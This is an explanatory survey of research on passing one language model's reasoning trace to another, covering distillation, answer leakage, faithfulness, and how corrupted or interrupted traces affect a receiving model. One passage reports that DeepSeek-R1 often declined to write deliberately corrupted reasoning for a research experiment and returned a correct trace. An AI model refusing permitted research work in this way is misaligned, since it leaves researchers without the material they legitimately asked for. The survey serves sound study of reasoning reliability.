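# Passing one model's reasoning to another: hand-over, distillation, and the split between reasoning and answering

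## What does it mean to pass one model's reasoning to another?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many current models write out long reasoning about a problem before they answer it. Because this reasoning is ordinary text, a second model can answer from it, continue it from where it stops, or learn to write similar text. Developers have a reason to try this, since a large model's reasoning is expensive to produce and a small model might be able to use it. However, reasoning that helped the model that wrote it may not help a different one.

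### Tokens, traces and training

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts.

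Most of that training consists of predicting existing text. For a text x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the quantity that training pushes up as a sum of logarithms:

log p(x₁ | x₀) + log p(x₂ | x₀, x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₀, x₁, x₂) + …

The bar means "given", so each term measures how probable the model made the actual next token. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller set of chosen examples, which the model learns to reproduce token by token.

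In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a question instead of reproducing a given text, and training makes the attempts that earn a higher reward more probable. When an answer can be checked, as with a sum or a program that must pass certain tests, a few lines of code can assign the reward.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a long trace first. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an experimental reasoning model, R1-Zero. The model had to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, and it earned one reward for a correct answer and another for using the tags. Neither reward constrained the content of the reasoning. During training,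 accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew much longer. They were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this slightly reduced performance. Training of this kind selects traces that help the model that wrote them reach the right answer, which does not guarantee that another model or a person can use them.

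The programmer Armin Ronacher shows in *What Is Reasoning* (2026) that a trace is the same sort of text as the answer, set apart from it by marker tokens. Users can read the traces of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Companies that keep their models' weights private usually hide the traces, and Ronacher presumes that users see a summary by a simpler model instead. Outsiders who want to reuse such a model's reasoning may then have only the summary to work with.

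A trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects what led the model to its answer. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) separates faithfulness from plausibility, because a trace can set out a valid derivation that is not the computation the model carried out. This may not matter much when a second model uses the trace, because a good derivation is enough for it to reach the answer, even if the first model got there another way.

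### Splitting the reasoning from the answer

Write q for a question, r for a reasoning trace and a for an answer. The probability that a model writes this trace and then this answer is

p(r, a | q) = p(r | q) p(a | q, r)

The factor p(r | q) is the probability of the trace given the question, and p(a | q, r) is the probability of the answer given both. *Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) wrote chain-of-thought reasoning in this form and used the same notation for several models linked together. The equation is the chain rule of probability and assumes nothing about language models, but it suits them because they write the trace before the answer. The order matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), when the large models of the day gave the answer before the reasoning, they scored about as well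 as with no reasoning.

A question can have many traces that end in the same answer. Its total probability is the sum over all of them:

p(a | q) = Σᵣ p(r | q) p(a | q, r)

Nobody can add up every possible text, so in practice a system uses one trace, or samples several and takes the commonest answer.

Ordinarily one set of weights supplies both factors. But the factor p(a | q, r) needs only a question and a piece of text as input, and any language model can take those. In a hand-over, model 1 writes the trace and model 2 answers from it:

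p₁(r | q) p₂(a | q, r)

Model 1 is the provider and model 2 the receiver. Neither model's weights change. The product is still a proper probability distribution, but it is neither model's own distribution, and the chain rule doesn't guarantee good answers. The receiver was trained to continue traces like its own, and the provider's trace may look quite different. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) studies whether models that learned to reason alone can cope with this mismatch.

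Distillation uses the trace earlier, as training material. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) had a large teacher model write explanations for a set of questions, discarded every explanation that ended in a wrong answer, and fine-tuned a small student model on the rest. They note that some bad explanations get through this filter, because a right answer does not guarantee right reasoning, especially on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning raises the student's probability p₂(r | q) for traces like the teacher's. The student then answers new questions without the teacher, sampling a trace and then an answer from p₂(r | q) p₂(a | q, r).

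"Distillation" also has an older, narrower meaning, in which the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities. The method used by Ho and colleagues does not do this, as they point out, but the word is now used for both. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that distillation cannot by itself advance the best models, because it needs an existing teacher, but that it can spread abilities quickly, even from models whose weights are private.

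A planner and an answerer are two models that a developer permanently assigns to those roles. The formula is the same as for a hand-over, but the developer can choose, prompt or train each model for its job, and r may be a short plan instead of the full trace used in a hand-over. The answer may also be a series of actions, such as edits to a program.

In January 2022, Wei and colleagues put eight worked examples with written-out reasoning before each test question. Accuracy on mathematical word problems rose sharply, but only in models with around 100 billion weights or more; smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. In December 2022, Ho and colleagues and *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022) both taught small models to reason directly, and similar work followed in 2023. On one set of arithmetic problems, Ho and colleagues' student model, with 6.7 billion weights, reached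 33%, compared with 5% when they only asked it to think step by step. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, with visible reasoning traces, and a set of smaller models distilled from it. Controlled studies of hand-over began to appear late that year, including Li and Goyal's in October, and continued through 2026.

### What crosses between the models

Inside a single model, the answer seems to depend on more than the words of the trace. As the model processes each token, its layers compute internal states, lists of numbers that it uses when processing later tokens. Software stores these in a key-value cache. When the model writes its answer, it uses the stored states for the question and for every token of the trace.

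Yet the cache holds no private notes. Levy and colleagues stress that it contains nothing that the same model could not recompute from the tokens, and that it exists to save time. They describe generation as one function M, applied repeatedly to a growing sequence S:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ means "add to the end". Their analogy is a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets. In each interval they can read the board and add one word. Whatever they work out and do not write down is gone, and they have to work it out again from the board.

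In a hand-over, the receiver gets only the provider's text, which it processes with its own weights to arrive at its own internal states. This is like reading someone else's notes, which may contain abbreviations and which the reader has to interpret with their own habits and knowledge. The text arrives complete, so any loss comes from the receiver not having the provider's way of reading it.

Levy and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show that text can work well for its author while meaning something else to others. A program computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence from the mathematics of counting, by writing 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42, using the earlier values to get each new one. A second program adds ten to every value it writes and subtracts ten whenever it reads one back, so it writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. Both get the right result, but anyone who takes the second program's 24 at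 face value will be wrong. The case doesn't show that real traces work this way, but hand-over offers a partial check on them. If an unrelated model regularly reaches the provider's answer from the trace, and could not have reached it alone, then a good part of what matters must be in the text as others read it.

Internal states differ from model to model. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, compared the caches of two models from the Qwen3 family, one with 4 billion weights and one with 0.6 billion, and found them far apart. They then trained a small network to translate one model's cache for another. Across their tests, translating the cache gave about 3 to 5% higher accuracy than passing text and produced answers two and a half times as fast. The text in that comparison was a brief analysis, not a long reasoning trace, so the result doesn't show how much a full trace would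 lose.

Others have since looked for simpler ways to pass states directly. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) observes that copies of one model can share caches as they are, while different models generally need a translation step. *Think Before You Speak* (October 2026) avoids a trained translator by blending two models' caches arithmetically. The caches must have the same dimensions, and the experiments used only Qwen3 models that split text into tokens in the same way. These methods are experimental, and ordinary multi-model systems pass text from one model to the next.

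*Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) observes that the provider model writes its reasoning trace without knowing which model will read it, and that the receiver cannot inspect the process behind the text to check whether the reasoning was sound.

### A worked example

Suppose the question is: 12 pens cost 9 pounds, so what do 20 pens cost? A provider might write this trace.

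> One pen costs 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75 pounds. So 20 pens cost 20 × 0.75 = 15 pounds.

A receiver that sees this trace and answers 15 has shown very little, because it may have followed the argument or just copied the last number. This problem is called answer leakage, which means that the part of the trace the receiver sees contains the correct final answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) address it in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* by having another model delete explicit statements of the answer. In the pens example, that would still leave "20 × 0.75", so the receiver would only have to multiply.

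Now cut the trace short.

> One pen costs 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75 pounds.

*Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides each trace into ten parts, shows the receiver more and more of it, and tests the receiver in two ways at each stage. The first test closes the trace, so the receiver must answer at once. In the pens problem, it would have to multiply 20 by 0.75 without writing anything down. This measures what the receiver can get out of the text as it stands. The second test leaves the trace open and lets the receiver go on reasoning, which measures whether it can build on a start that another model made. A correct answer in the second test is harder to interpret, because the receiver might begin again from the question, as it surely could with the pens problem. Li and Goyal therefore use problems that the receiver solves at most once in eight attempts by itself.

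Finally, put in a wrong step.

> One pen costs 9 ÷ 12 = 0.80 pounds. So 20 pens cost 20 × 0.80 = 16 pounds.

Only the division is wrong, and the later steps follow from it. A receiver that answers 16 has followed the error. One that answers 15 has either caught the mistake or ignored the trace, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Aggarwal and colleagues run this test on questions that the receiver gets right unaided, so if it switches to a wrong answer, the trace is the likely cause. They also tell the provider to leave the final result out of the altered trace, so that the receiver can't just copy the 16. Li and Goyal use a cruder disturbance. They interrupt a model's correct reasoning with the start of its reasoning about a different question and check whether the model recovers.

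A receiving model that ignored every trace would do perfectly on the wrong-step test but gain nothing from a good trace, so resistance to bad traces is not a strength by itself.

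## Can a model answer correctly from reasoning it did not write?

In most tests so far, a model can answer correctly from reasoning it did not write. A small model that reads a stronger model's complete trace usually gives the stronger model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. It is harder to say how much of this success comes from answer leakage, where the trace contains the answer, and on some questions the receiving model could have answered correctly without the trace.

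### What a complete trace is worth

Cheng and colleagues paired three providers with four weaker receivers, all open-weight reasoning models. Two of the providers were versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights each, and the third was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with about 20 billion. The receivers had between 0.6 and 8 billion. The models answered AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, ten-option exam questions from MMLU-Pro, and ZebraLogic puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out details such as who lives in which house and what each person owns.

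Each model first answered the questions using its own full reasoning, which gave a baseline for the receivers. On AIME, the providers scored between 70% and 84% alone and the receivers between 16% and 46%. The smallest receiver solved only 8% of the ZebraLogic puzzles. When the receivers were given complete traces from the providers, they closed nearly all of the gap. Averaged over the twelve pairs, their scores differed from their providers' by 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. A rough check suggested that some of the remaining ZebraLogic gap came from badly formatted answers.

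All the traces in that experiment went from a better model to a worse one. Pal and colleagues handed traces over in both directions between five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Their main test used 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, each of which gives a patient's notes and asks for a clinical value that the model has to calculate. With stated answers deleted from the traces, the five models got these shares of the questions right:

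| Trace supplied | Nemotron-1.5B | OpenThinker-7B | GPT-OSS-20B | QwQ-32B | DAPO-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| The model's own | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Nemotron-1.5B's | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| OpenThinker-7B's | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| GPT-OSS-20B's | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

OpenThinker-7B gained the most. Its accuracy rose from 0.24 with its own traces to 0.44 with GPT-OSS-20B's, which matched GPT-OSS-20B itself. With traces from Nemotron-1.5B, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell to 0.24, from 0.43 with its own trace and 0.45 with none. All three larger models fell to about OpenThinker's own accuracy with its traces. With only 100 questions, a difference of a few hundredths means little, but these drops are much larger.

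On a second task, where the models had to infer an instruction from five examples, it hardly mattered whose trace they read. The average score for similarity to the correct instruction was between 0.57 and 0.61 with a trace and 0.55 without one, so reasoning added little on this task and any trace could help only slightly.

### Copying the answer or using the steps

Pal and colleagues also ran the medical test with the answers left in the traces, which gives a direct estimate of how much the models would have copied. With GPT-OSS-20B's intact traces, Nemotron-1.5B's score rose from 0.10 to 0.39. Without the stated answers it rose only to 0.26, so a little under half of the gain depended on them. OpenThinker-7B did no worse without the answers, scoring 0.44 compared with 0.40 with them, perhaps because it could finish a calculation that the smaller model could not.

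For each question, Cheng and colleagues compared the first of the ten trace prefixes at which the receiver answered correctly, taking the majority of five attempts, with the first prefix that explicitly contained the correct answer. They did this for both the forced-answer and free-continuation tests.

On AIME the results were almost opposite. When the receiver had to answer at once, 94.5% of first correct answers came at or after answer leakage. The four receivers differ a good deal in ability, yet they improved almost together as the prefix grew, as one would expect if they all depended on the same number appearing in the text. When the receiver could continue, 88.1% of its first correct answers came before answer leakage. Both percentages exclude questions that the provider got wrong or that the receiver never got right.

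The method for detecting leakage is crude, because it counts an AIME answer as leaked once the correct integer appears anywhere in the trace as a separate number, even by coincidence. Coincidental matches could make the first percentage a little too high, but they could only make the second too low, so the finding that free receivers often succeed before seeing the answer is fairly safe.

To exclude problems that a free receiver could solve by itself, the study separately examined AIME cases in which the receiver failed without a trace but succeeded with a prefix of the trace that did not yet contain the answer. There were 494 such prefixes. A language model sorted them by the kind of help they contained, labelling 235 as a general approach, 234 as concrete intermediate results and 25 as mixed or unclear. The researchers checked 50 of these labels and agreed with 42.

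One of the approach cases concerns a game in which players take turns to remove 1 or 4 tokens. The prefix defines a losing position and gives the rule for finding such positions from smaller ones, but it hasn't worked out the pattern. In one of the cases with intermediate results, the problem asks how many triples of non-negative whole numbers satisfy two equations, the first being a + b + c = 300. The prefix has already reduced the second to

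100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000

which leaves the receiver with a much easier equation to work on. A few of the 494 successes may be luck, since each receiver had several chances to be right for the first time. Still, it seems clear that receivers can use another model's steps, although Li and Goyal found that they often fail to do so on problems far beyond their own ability.

Results on MMLU-Pro differ because they depend largely on what the receiver already knows. The receivers' scores differed before they had seen any of the trace, and their ranking stayed mostly the same until near the end. Even when receivers had to answer immediately, 64.4% of first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer. These can't all be credited to the provider's reasoning, because a receiver that picks the right option after reading a fifth of a trace might have picked it without the trace.

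A ZebraLogic answer is a grid of facts, which a trace fills in gradually. In 40.1% of cases, forced receivers first got the grid right before the trace had stated all of it. But by their first correct answer, the trace had stated 82.8% of the facts on average, so the receivers were mostly collecting stated facts and filling small gaps. Free receivers needed only 37.7% of the facts on average and worked out the rest. A yes-or-no measure of whether the answer has leaked misses most of this gradual leakage.

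In *CoT-X*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted to save computing time by having a large model reason once and a small one answer from a shortened version of the trace, in some cases only 64 tokens long. On their hardware, a model with 32 billion weights produced under 60 tokens a second, while the smallest models produced more than 380.

To shorten a trace, their system has a summarising model, Qwen3-32B, divide it into segments and give each segment s an importance score:

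I(s) = 0.3 D(s) + 0.2 K(s) + 0.25 L(s) + 0.25 C(s)

Here D is the number of inference steps, K the density of specialist terms, L the segment's logical links to other segments and C its closeness to the conclusion. The researchers chose the weights by judgement. The system then adjusts the scores with a version of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, so that a segment's score also depends on the importance of the segments linked to it. It keeps the highest-scoring segments that fit within the limit, puts them back in their original order and adds short connecting sentences where the argument has gaps.

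The test consisted of 7,501 multiple-choice questions from Japanese medical licensing exams. Eight models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families each served as both provider and receiver, which gives 64 pairs, including each model paired with itself. Receivers averaged 0.52 with 64 tokens of summary and 0.37 with the first 64 tokens of the original trace. The summaries' advantage shrank as the token limit rose, and beyond about 512 tokens extra text added little.

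This doesn't show that the receivers used the reasoning. The 64-token summary is meant to keep the conclusion and the main evidence for it, while the opening of a trace will rarely contain the answer. Bi and colleagues did not remove stated answers, so some of the 15-point difference may come from copying them. The summariser, Qwen3-32B, might also have added its own knowledge, since it scored 80.4% on the same exams when it did its own reasoning.

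The comparison with truncated traces also doesn't show whether the average receiver needs help. The eight models averaged 51.2% on these exams with their own full reasoning, about the same as with a 64-token summary. The benefit of such short summaries must therefore come from saving time and from particular pairs, above all a large provider with a small receiver.

### How errors spread

If a trace largely determines the receiver's answer, models that receive the same trace will tend to agree. On the medical calculations, Pal and colleagues found that agreement between models rose from a baseline of 25% to 66% when they shared a trace. A single model's agreement with itself across runs was only 20% to about 50%. Some of the new agreement was on the same wrong answer, even though the traces no longer stated an answer.

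They also tried building each trace from several models. At each step, two models proposed short continuations and a third chose the one it assigned the highest probability. These combined traces produced the most agreement, but the receivers' average accuracy was 0.38 to 0.40, barely above the 0.37 to 0.39 they reached with ordinary traces from the three larger models.

Reinforcement learning can make a model's traces lead other models to the same answer more often without making that answer more likely to be right. The same researchers trained two small models on medical calculations and gave their traces, from before and after training, to the five models in the main study. One was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Its own accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.18. Agreement among the models that received its traces rose from 0.11 to 0.39, but their accuracy went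 from 0.30 to 0.29. For the other model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.46 and the receivers' accuracy from 0.25 to 0.44. Its own accuracy had improved far more than the first model's, from 0.12 to 0.45, which may be why the receivers' accuracy also rose.

People may favour the traces that make models agree. Pal and colleagues asked 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare to rate medical traces for clarity and ease of following. Ratings rose more closely with agreement between models than with accuracy. The evidence is weak because the study compared only four sources of traces and the participants didn't have to calculate anything from what they read. But GPT-OSS-20B's traces helped other models about as much as DAPO-32B's did, even though people rated them significantly lower for clarity, so traces that help models may not suit people.

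Agreement between receivers can be measured without knowing the correct answer, so it would be useful if it could show when a provider has reasoned for long enough. Cheng and colleagues tested this on their AIME traces. When they cut the trace at the first point where two forced receivers agreed, accuracy was 27 points below the provider's. A stricter rule, which required all four receivers to agree at two successive prefixes, used 82% of the trace and gave accuracy 1.5 points above the provider's.

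In 92% of cases, though, the stricter agreement came after the trace had stated the correct answer. The forced receivers were therefore mostly repeating a number the provider had already written, and they might have repeated a wrong one just as readily. Because all four models read the same trace, their answers are not independent.

Aggarwal and colleagues set out to measure the effect of wrong reasoning. Their study first appeared in February 2026 as *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability*, and they revised and retitled it in November. They paired four providers with seven receivers and tested them on two sets of arithmetic word problems (GSM8K and SVAMP) and two sets of multiple-choice questions (ARC for school science and CommonsenseQA for everyday knowledge). They calculated three measures for each pair.

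Verifiability = questions on which the receiver reaches the provider's answer from its trace ÷ all questions

Correctability = questions the receiver gets wrong alone but right with the trace ÷ questions it gets wrong alone

Deceptiveness = questions the receiver gets right alone but wrong with a corrupted trace ÷ questions it gets right alone

For the last measure, the provider rewrote its own reasoning so that it led to a wrong result. The averages over all 28 pairs, in percent, were:

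| Measure | GSM8K | SVAMP | ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | 96.6 | 96.0 | 81.9 | 80.5 |
| Correctability | 73.2 | 73.4 | 64.0 | 74.0 |
| Deceptiveness | 49.2 | 40.4 | 27.9 | 29.9 |

On GSM8K, a corrupted trace overturned about half of a receiver's correct answers. The arithmetic sets had both the highest verifiability and the highest deceptiveness. A receiver that reliably follows a chain of calculations will also follow one that contains errors.

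The lower figures on the multiple-choice sets could mean that the traces pointed less clearly to one answer, or that the receivers more often had an answer of their own to use instead. The experiment can't separate these explanations, although the MMLU-Pro results give some support to the second.

All four question sets are older than the models, so the models might have been trained on them. To check whether this mattered, the researchers generated 250 new questions in the style of each set and repeated the experiment. The results were similar, with deceptiveness at 50.1% on the new GSM8K questions, so memorisation doesn't explain the main pattern.

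The quality of the corrupted traces is a more serious problem. Annotators examined a sample, and 24.5% of the traces whose coherence they agreed on were incoherent. A receiver that answers wrongly after reading an incoherent trace may have been confused by it rather than persuaded by a plausible but mistaken argument. The measure shows that bad traces do harm, but it does not separate these two causes.

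### Does the provider or the receiver matter more?

According to Aggarwal and colleagues, the benefit of shared reasoning depends more on the model that receives it, while the harm depends more on the model that provides it. On GSM8K, average correctability, which measures the benefit, differed by 50 points between the best and worst receivers but by only six between providers. Deceptiveness, which measures the harm, differed by 66 points between providers and 35 between receivers.

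The rankings support the same conclusion. Kendall's τ measures how similar two rankings are, with 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Receivers ranked by correctability fell in a similar order whichever provider wrote the traces, with an average τ of 0.67, while the order of the providers depended heavily on the receiver, with a τ of 0.13.

A receiver's size did not reliably predict how well it used another model's reasoning. With the help of a trace, Llama3.2-3B corrected 80.9% of its GSM8K errors, while Falcon3-10B, about three times larger, corrected 48.9%. Llama3.1-70B corrected 99.2% of its errors on GSM8K but only 45.1% on ARC. It was also easier to mislead than Phi4-14B on all four datasets, despite being five times larger. Anyone choosing a receiver would have to test it on the intended task.

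However, the baseline may be too low. Most receivers got most GSM8K questions wrong on their own. Out of the same pool, Gemma2-2B answered 40 correctly and Phi4-14B answered 456. These are school arithmetic problems, and a model like Phi4-14B normally solves the great majority when it writes out the steps. The low scores suggest that the receivers answered without reasoning first. If so, correctability compares reading another model's reasoning with not reasoning at all, and the receiver could have avoided many of the "corrected" errors by reasoning for itself.

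The prompt for the uncorrupted traces also asked the provider to state its final answer, and the paper does not mention removing it, so high verifiability could come partly from copying that answer. Neither problem affects the AIME comparison by Cheng and colleagues in the same way, because their receivers' baseline included full reasoning and they tracked when the answer appeared.

The finding about harm also needs qualifying, because part of the 66-point range between providers reflects whether a model will write bad reasoning on request. DeepSeek-R1 was the least misleading provider on every set, largely because it often declined to corrupt its reasoning and returned a correct trace. Phi4-Reasoning was the most misleading on every set. This willingness is a poor guide to how much damage a model's mistakes would do in ordinary use, where it makes them without being told to, as Nemotron-1.5B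 did in the medical experiment.

Transfer may also depend on how well the provider and receiver match. Bi and colleagues found that reasoning consistently transferred better between models of the same family, and they suggest that such models write and read reasoning in more compatible forms. DeepSeek traces worked better for Qwen3 receivers than Qwen3 traces did for DeepSeek receivers. This difference may just reflect ability, because the Qwen3 models were much better at the exams. Qwen3-8B beat the 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model by more than 40 points when each worked alone.

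Provider ability doesn't explain the family advantage as easily, because if the advantage holds for DeepSeek receivers, they did better with traces from weaker DeepSeek models than with traces from stronger Qwen3 models. These DeepSeek models are older Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's traces, so how a model learned to reason may matter more than where its weights came from. The advantage is probably modest when the receiver sees the complete trace. Two of the receivers that Cheng and colleagues tested came from outside the Qwen family, and complete traces still brought the receivers as a group almost level with their providers.

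*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) found a weak tendency for more accurate models to provide reasoning that helps other models less. The study collected 84,396 traces from 12 open-weight reasoning models and gave portions of increasing length to two small models that had no special training in reasoning. It scored each provider by the average accuracy of its receivers over all the portions, using only problems that every provider had solved. This score had a correlation of −0.39 with the provider's own accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked 11th for helpfulness.

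The length of the traces did not explain this. Answers appearing early in the traces don't seem to explain it either, because the ranking of providers stayed similar when the researchers used only the portions before the answer appeared. A strong model may leave out steps that it doesn't need to write down but a weaker reader needs to see. The pattern has clear exceptions, though, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. A correlation over 12 models is also weak evidence.

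These results are compatible with the losses that Pal and colleagues saw from weak providers. Weak models write more traces that lead to wrong answers, and those traces cause losses. But among traces that reach correct answers, those from the best models are not necessarily the easiest to use. Roytburg and colleagues left out models with hidden traces, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is uncertain whether this tendency extends to the most capable systems.

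### Why a useful trace need not be faithful

A successful hand-over shows that the text contained enough for that receiver to reach the answer, but not that the trace reflects how the provider reached it. A provider might have memorized the answer to an AIME problem during training and still write out a correct derivation, which would help the receiver just as much. Cheng and colleagues therefore warn against treating successful transfer as evidence of faithfulness.

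Receivers followed many of the corrupted traces that Aggarwal and colleagues used, even though the providers had written them on instruction after reaching a different answer. Those traces could not be a record of how the providers had reached that answer, so a successful hand-over does not prove that a trace is faithful. A trace may also be faithful when the hand-over fails, because the provider may have used a private code, like the program that adds ten to every value it writes.

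Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested whether a trace helps to predict other answers from the model that wrote it, which is closer to a test of faithfulness. Three models with 7 or 8 billion weights read passages from Wikipedia and answered a question about each, reasoning step by step. GPT-5-mini then predicted the same model's answer to another question about the same passage, first without the trace and then with it. Over 1,204 pairs of questions, a trace from Llama-3-8B raised the share of exactly correct predictions about that model by 24.0 percentage points.

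Llama's traces also helped predict the other two models' answers, with an average gain of 18.2 points. Those models' own traces gave gains of 18.4 and 22.3 points, so Llama's reasoning predicted their answers nearly as well as their own did.

One of their examples suggests why. The question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without a trace, GPT-5-mini predicted that the model would give a date. The trace included the observation that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and with it GPT-5-mini correctly changed its prediction to "no answer". The trace helped by supplying a fact about the passage, which would be just as useful for predicting any other careful reader's answer.

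These were small models prompted to reason, and the result may differ for models trained to reason at length. Each model's own traces also predicted its answers somewhat better than another model's traces did, so a small part of what a trace contains may be specific to the model that wrote it.

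## Can a model carry on from another model's unfinished reasoning?

A model can usually carry on from another model's unfinished reasoning when it could have solved the problem alone. On problems far beyond its ability, it seldom reaches the answer even when a stronger model has given it a correct start. Models also differ widely in how well they return to the question after a misleading passage, and their scores on ordinary tests predict this poorly.

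### Why joining midway is harder

A receiver with a finished trace mostly has to find the conclusion. With an unfinished trace, it has to judge what is right so far, work out what is missing and supply it. If r₁ is the provider's part of the trace and r₂ is the receiver's continuation, the probability of that continuation followed by an answer a is

p₂(r₂ | q, r₁) p₂(a | q, r₁, r₂)

Training prepares the receiver poorly for the first factor, because it gives a model little practice in continuing someone else's text.

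*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a small version of this problem. Its models learn to mark a failed line of reasoning and return to an earlier step. Software then deletes the failed part and inserts a short note about what went wrong. Learning to go back does not by itself teach a model to continue from a note it did not write, so the researchers added artificial notes to the training examples.

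### Returning to the question after a distraction

Li and Goyal tested 15 open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. One of their two measures, recoverability, is the share of questions a model still answers correctly after a misleading passage interrupts its correct reasoning. They cut the model's own correct trace at one of five points, from the start to 80% of the way through, and inserted "Wait. Let me think" followed by the first fifth of the same model's trace for a different question. A model that follows the inserted passage will solve the wrong problem.

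The main comparison used 200 mathematics questions that every model had answered correctly in all eight attempts, so any large loss must come from the interruption. On average, the models recovered 74.9% of the time, and 59.1% of the time on coding questions. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average on the ordinary mathematics tests (82.6%) but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time.

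The table gives the mathematics results for seven of the models, in percent. The last two columns cover only interruptions at the very start. For the last column, Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the model's original trace. The R1-Qwen models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Ordinary tests | Recovery, all positions | Recovery, interrupted at start | Same, first paragraph kept |
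|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | 16.5 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8 | 32.5 | 75.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7 | 53.0 | 64.5 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 21.0 | 74.5 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 | 18.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5 | 60.6 | 44.0 | 89.0 |

Interruptions at the start did the most harm. Models tend to begin a trace by restating the question, which adds no information beyond the prompt. Yet keeping that first paragraph raised average recovery from these interruptions from 56% to 85% across the 15 models. AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B improved a lot but stayed below 60%. With later interruptions, the text should already have included the opening paragraph, and scores moved in both directions, so only the improvement at the start clearly supports the idea that restating the question helps a model recover.

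The inserted passages were in each model's own style. To test how models handle another model's writing, Li and Goyal repeated the test with passages from five other models. All but one of the 15 scores changed by less than five points.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found much better recovery in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They interrupted nine open-weight models between 10% and 90% of the way through their own correct traces. The interruptions included a false mathematical statement, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic. In most cases, a majority of the eight continuations were still correct on nearly every problem, and larger models generally did better.

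Both studies tested QwQ-32B and several DeepSeek models, so the choice of models can't explain the whole difference. The length of the interruptions probably matters more. Most of the interruptions in von Recum and colleagues' study were a single step long, whereas a fifth of a long trace can run to many paragraphs. The models in their study also always had at least a tenth of their own trace to return to.

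Recovery often began with an expression of doubt, such as "wait". Adding that word after the start of unrelated reasoning, a tenth of the way into the trace, raised recovery on logic problems by 20.5 points. Adding it after a wrong reasoning step raised recovery by less than one point.

The most consistent harm came from having another model paraphrase the trace so far, even though this left the content unchanged. The paraphrase removed many of the expressions of doubt, and the original model continued in the same assured style. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell from a normal 15.3% to 7.6%. Most of the models then wrote shorter traces and made more mistakes. A receiver may therefore pick up a provider's manner of reasoning along with its content, which can reduce accuracy even when the content is right.

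### Building on a good start

Li and Goyal's other measure, guidability, is the share of problems that a model solves after reading the first part of a stronger model's correct trace. They tested each model only on problems it had solved at most once in eight attempts. In mathematics, the five best models had too few such problems, so only the other ten were tested. The stronger models were DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B, and the model being tested saw the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the trace.

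On the problems that were this hard for all ten models, no model averaged above 9.2% across the four trace lengths. R1-Qwen-32B had that highest average, and it scored 14.2% when given 80% of the trace.

Scores were higher, between 19.7% and 35.0%, when Li and Goyal chose the problems separately for each model. But on average 18.6% of those openings already contained the correct answer, and the models didn't always accept it. Given 80% of the guide's trace, R1-Qwen-1.5B got 43.0% of the problems right, although the trace already contained the answer in 46.2% of cases. Some models rejected correct reasoning and continued with incorrect reasoning instead.

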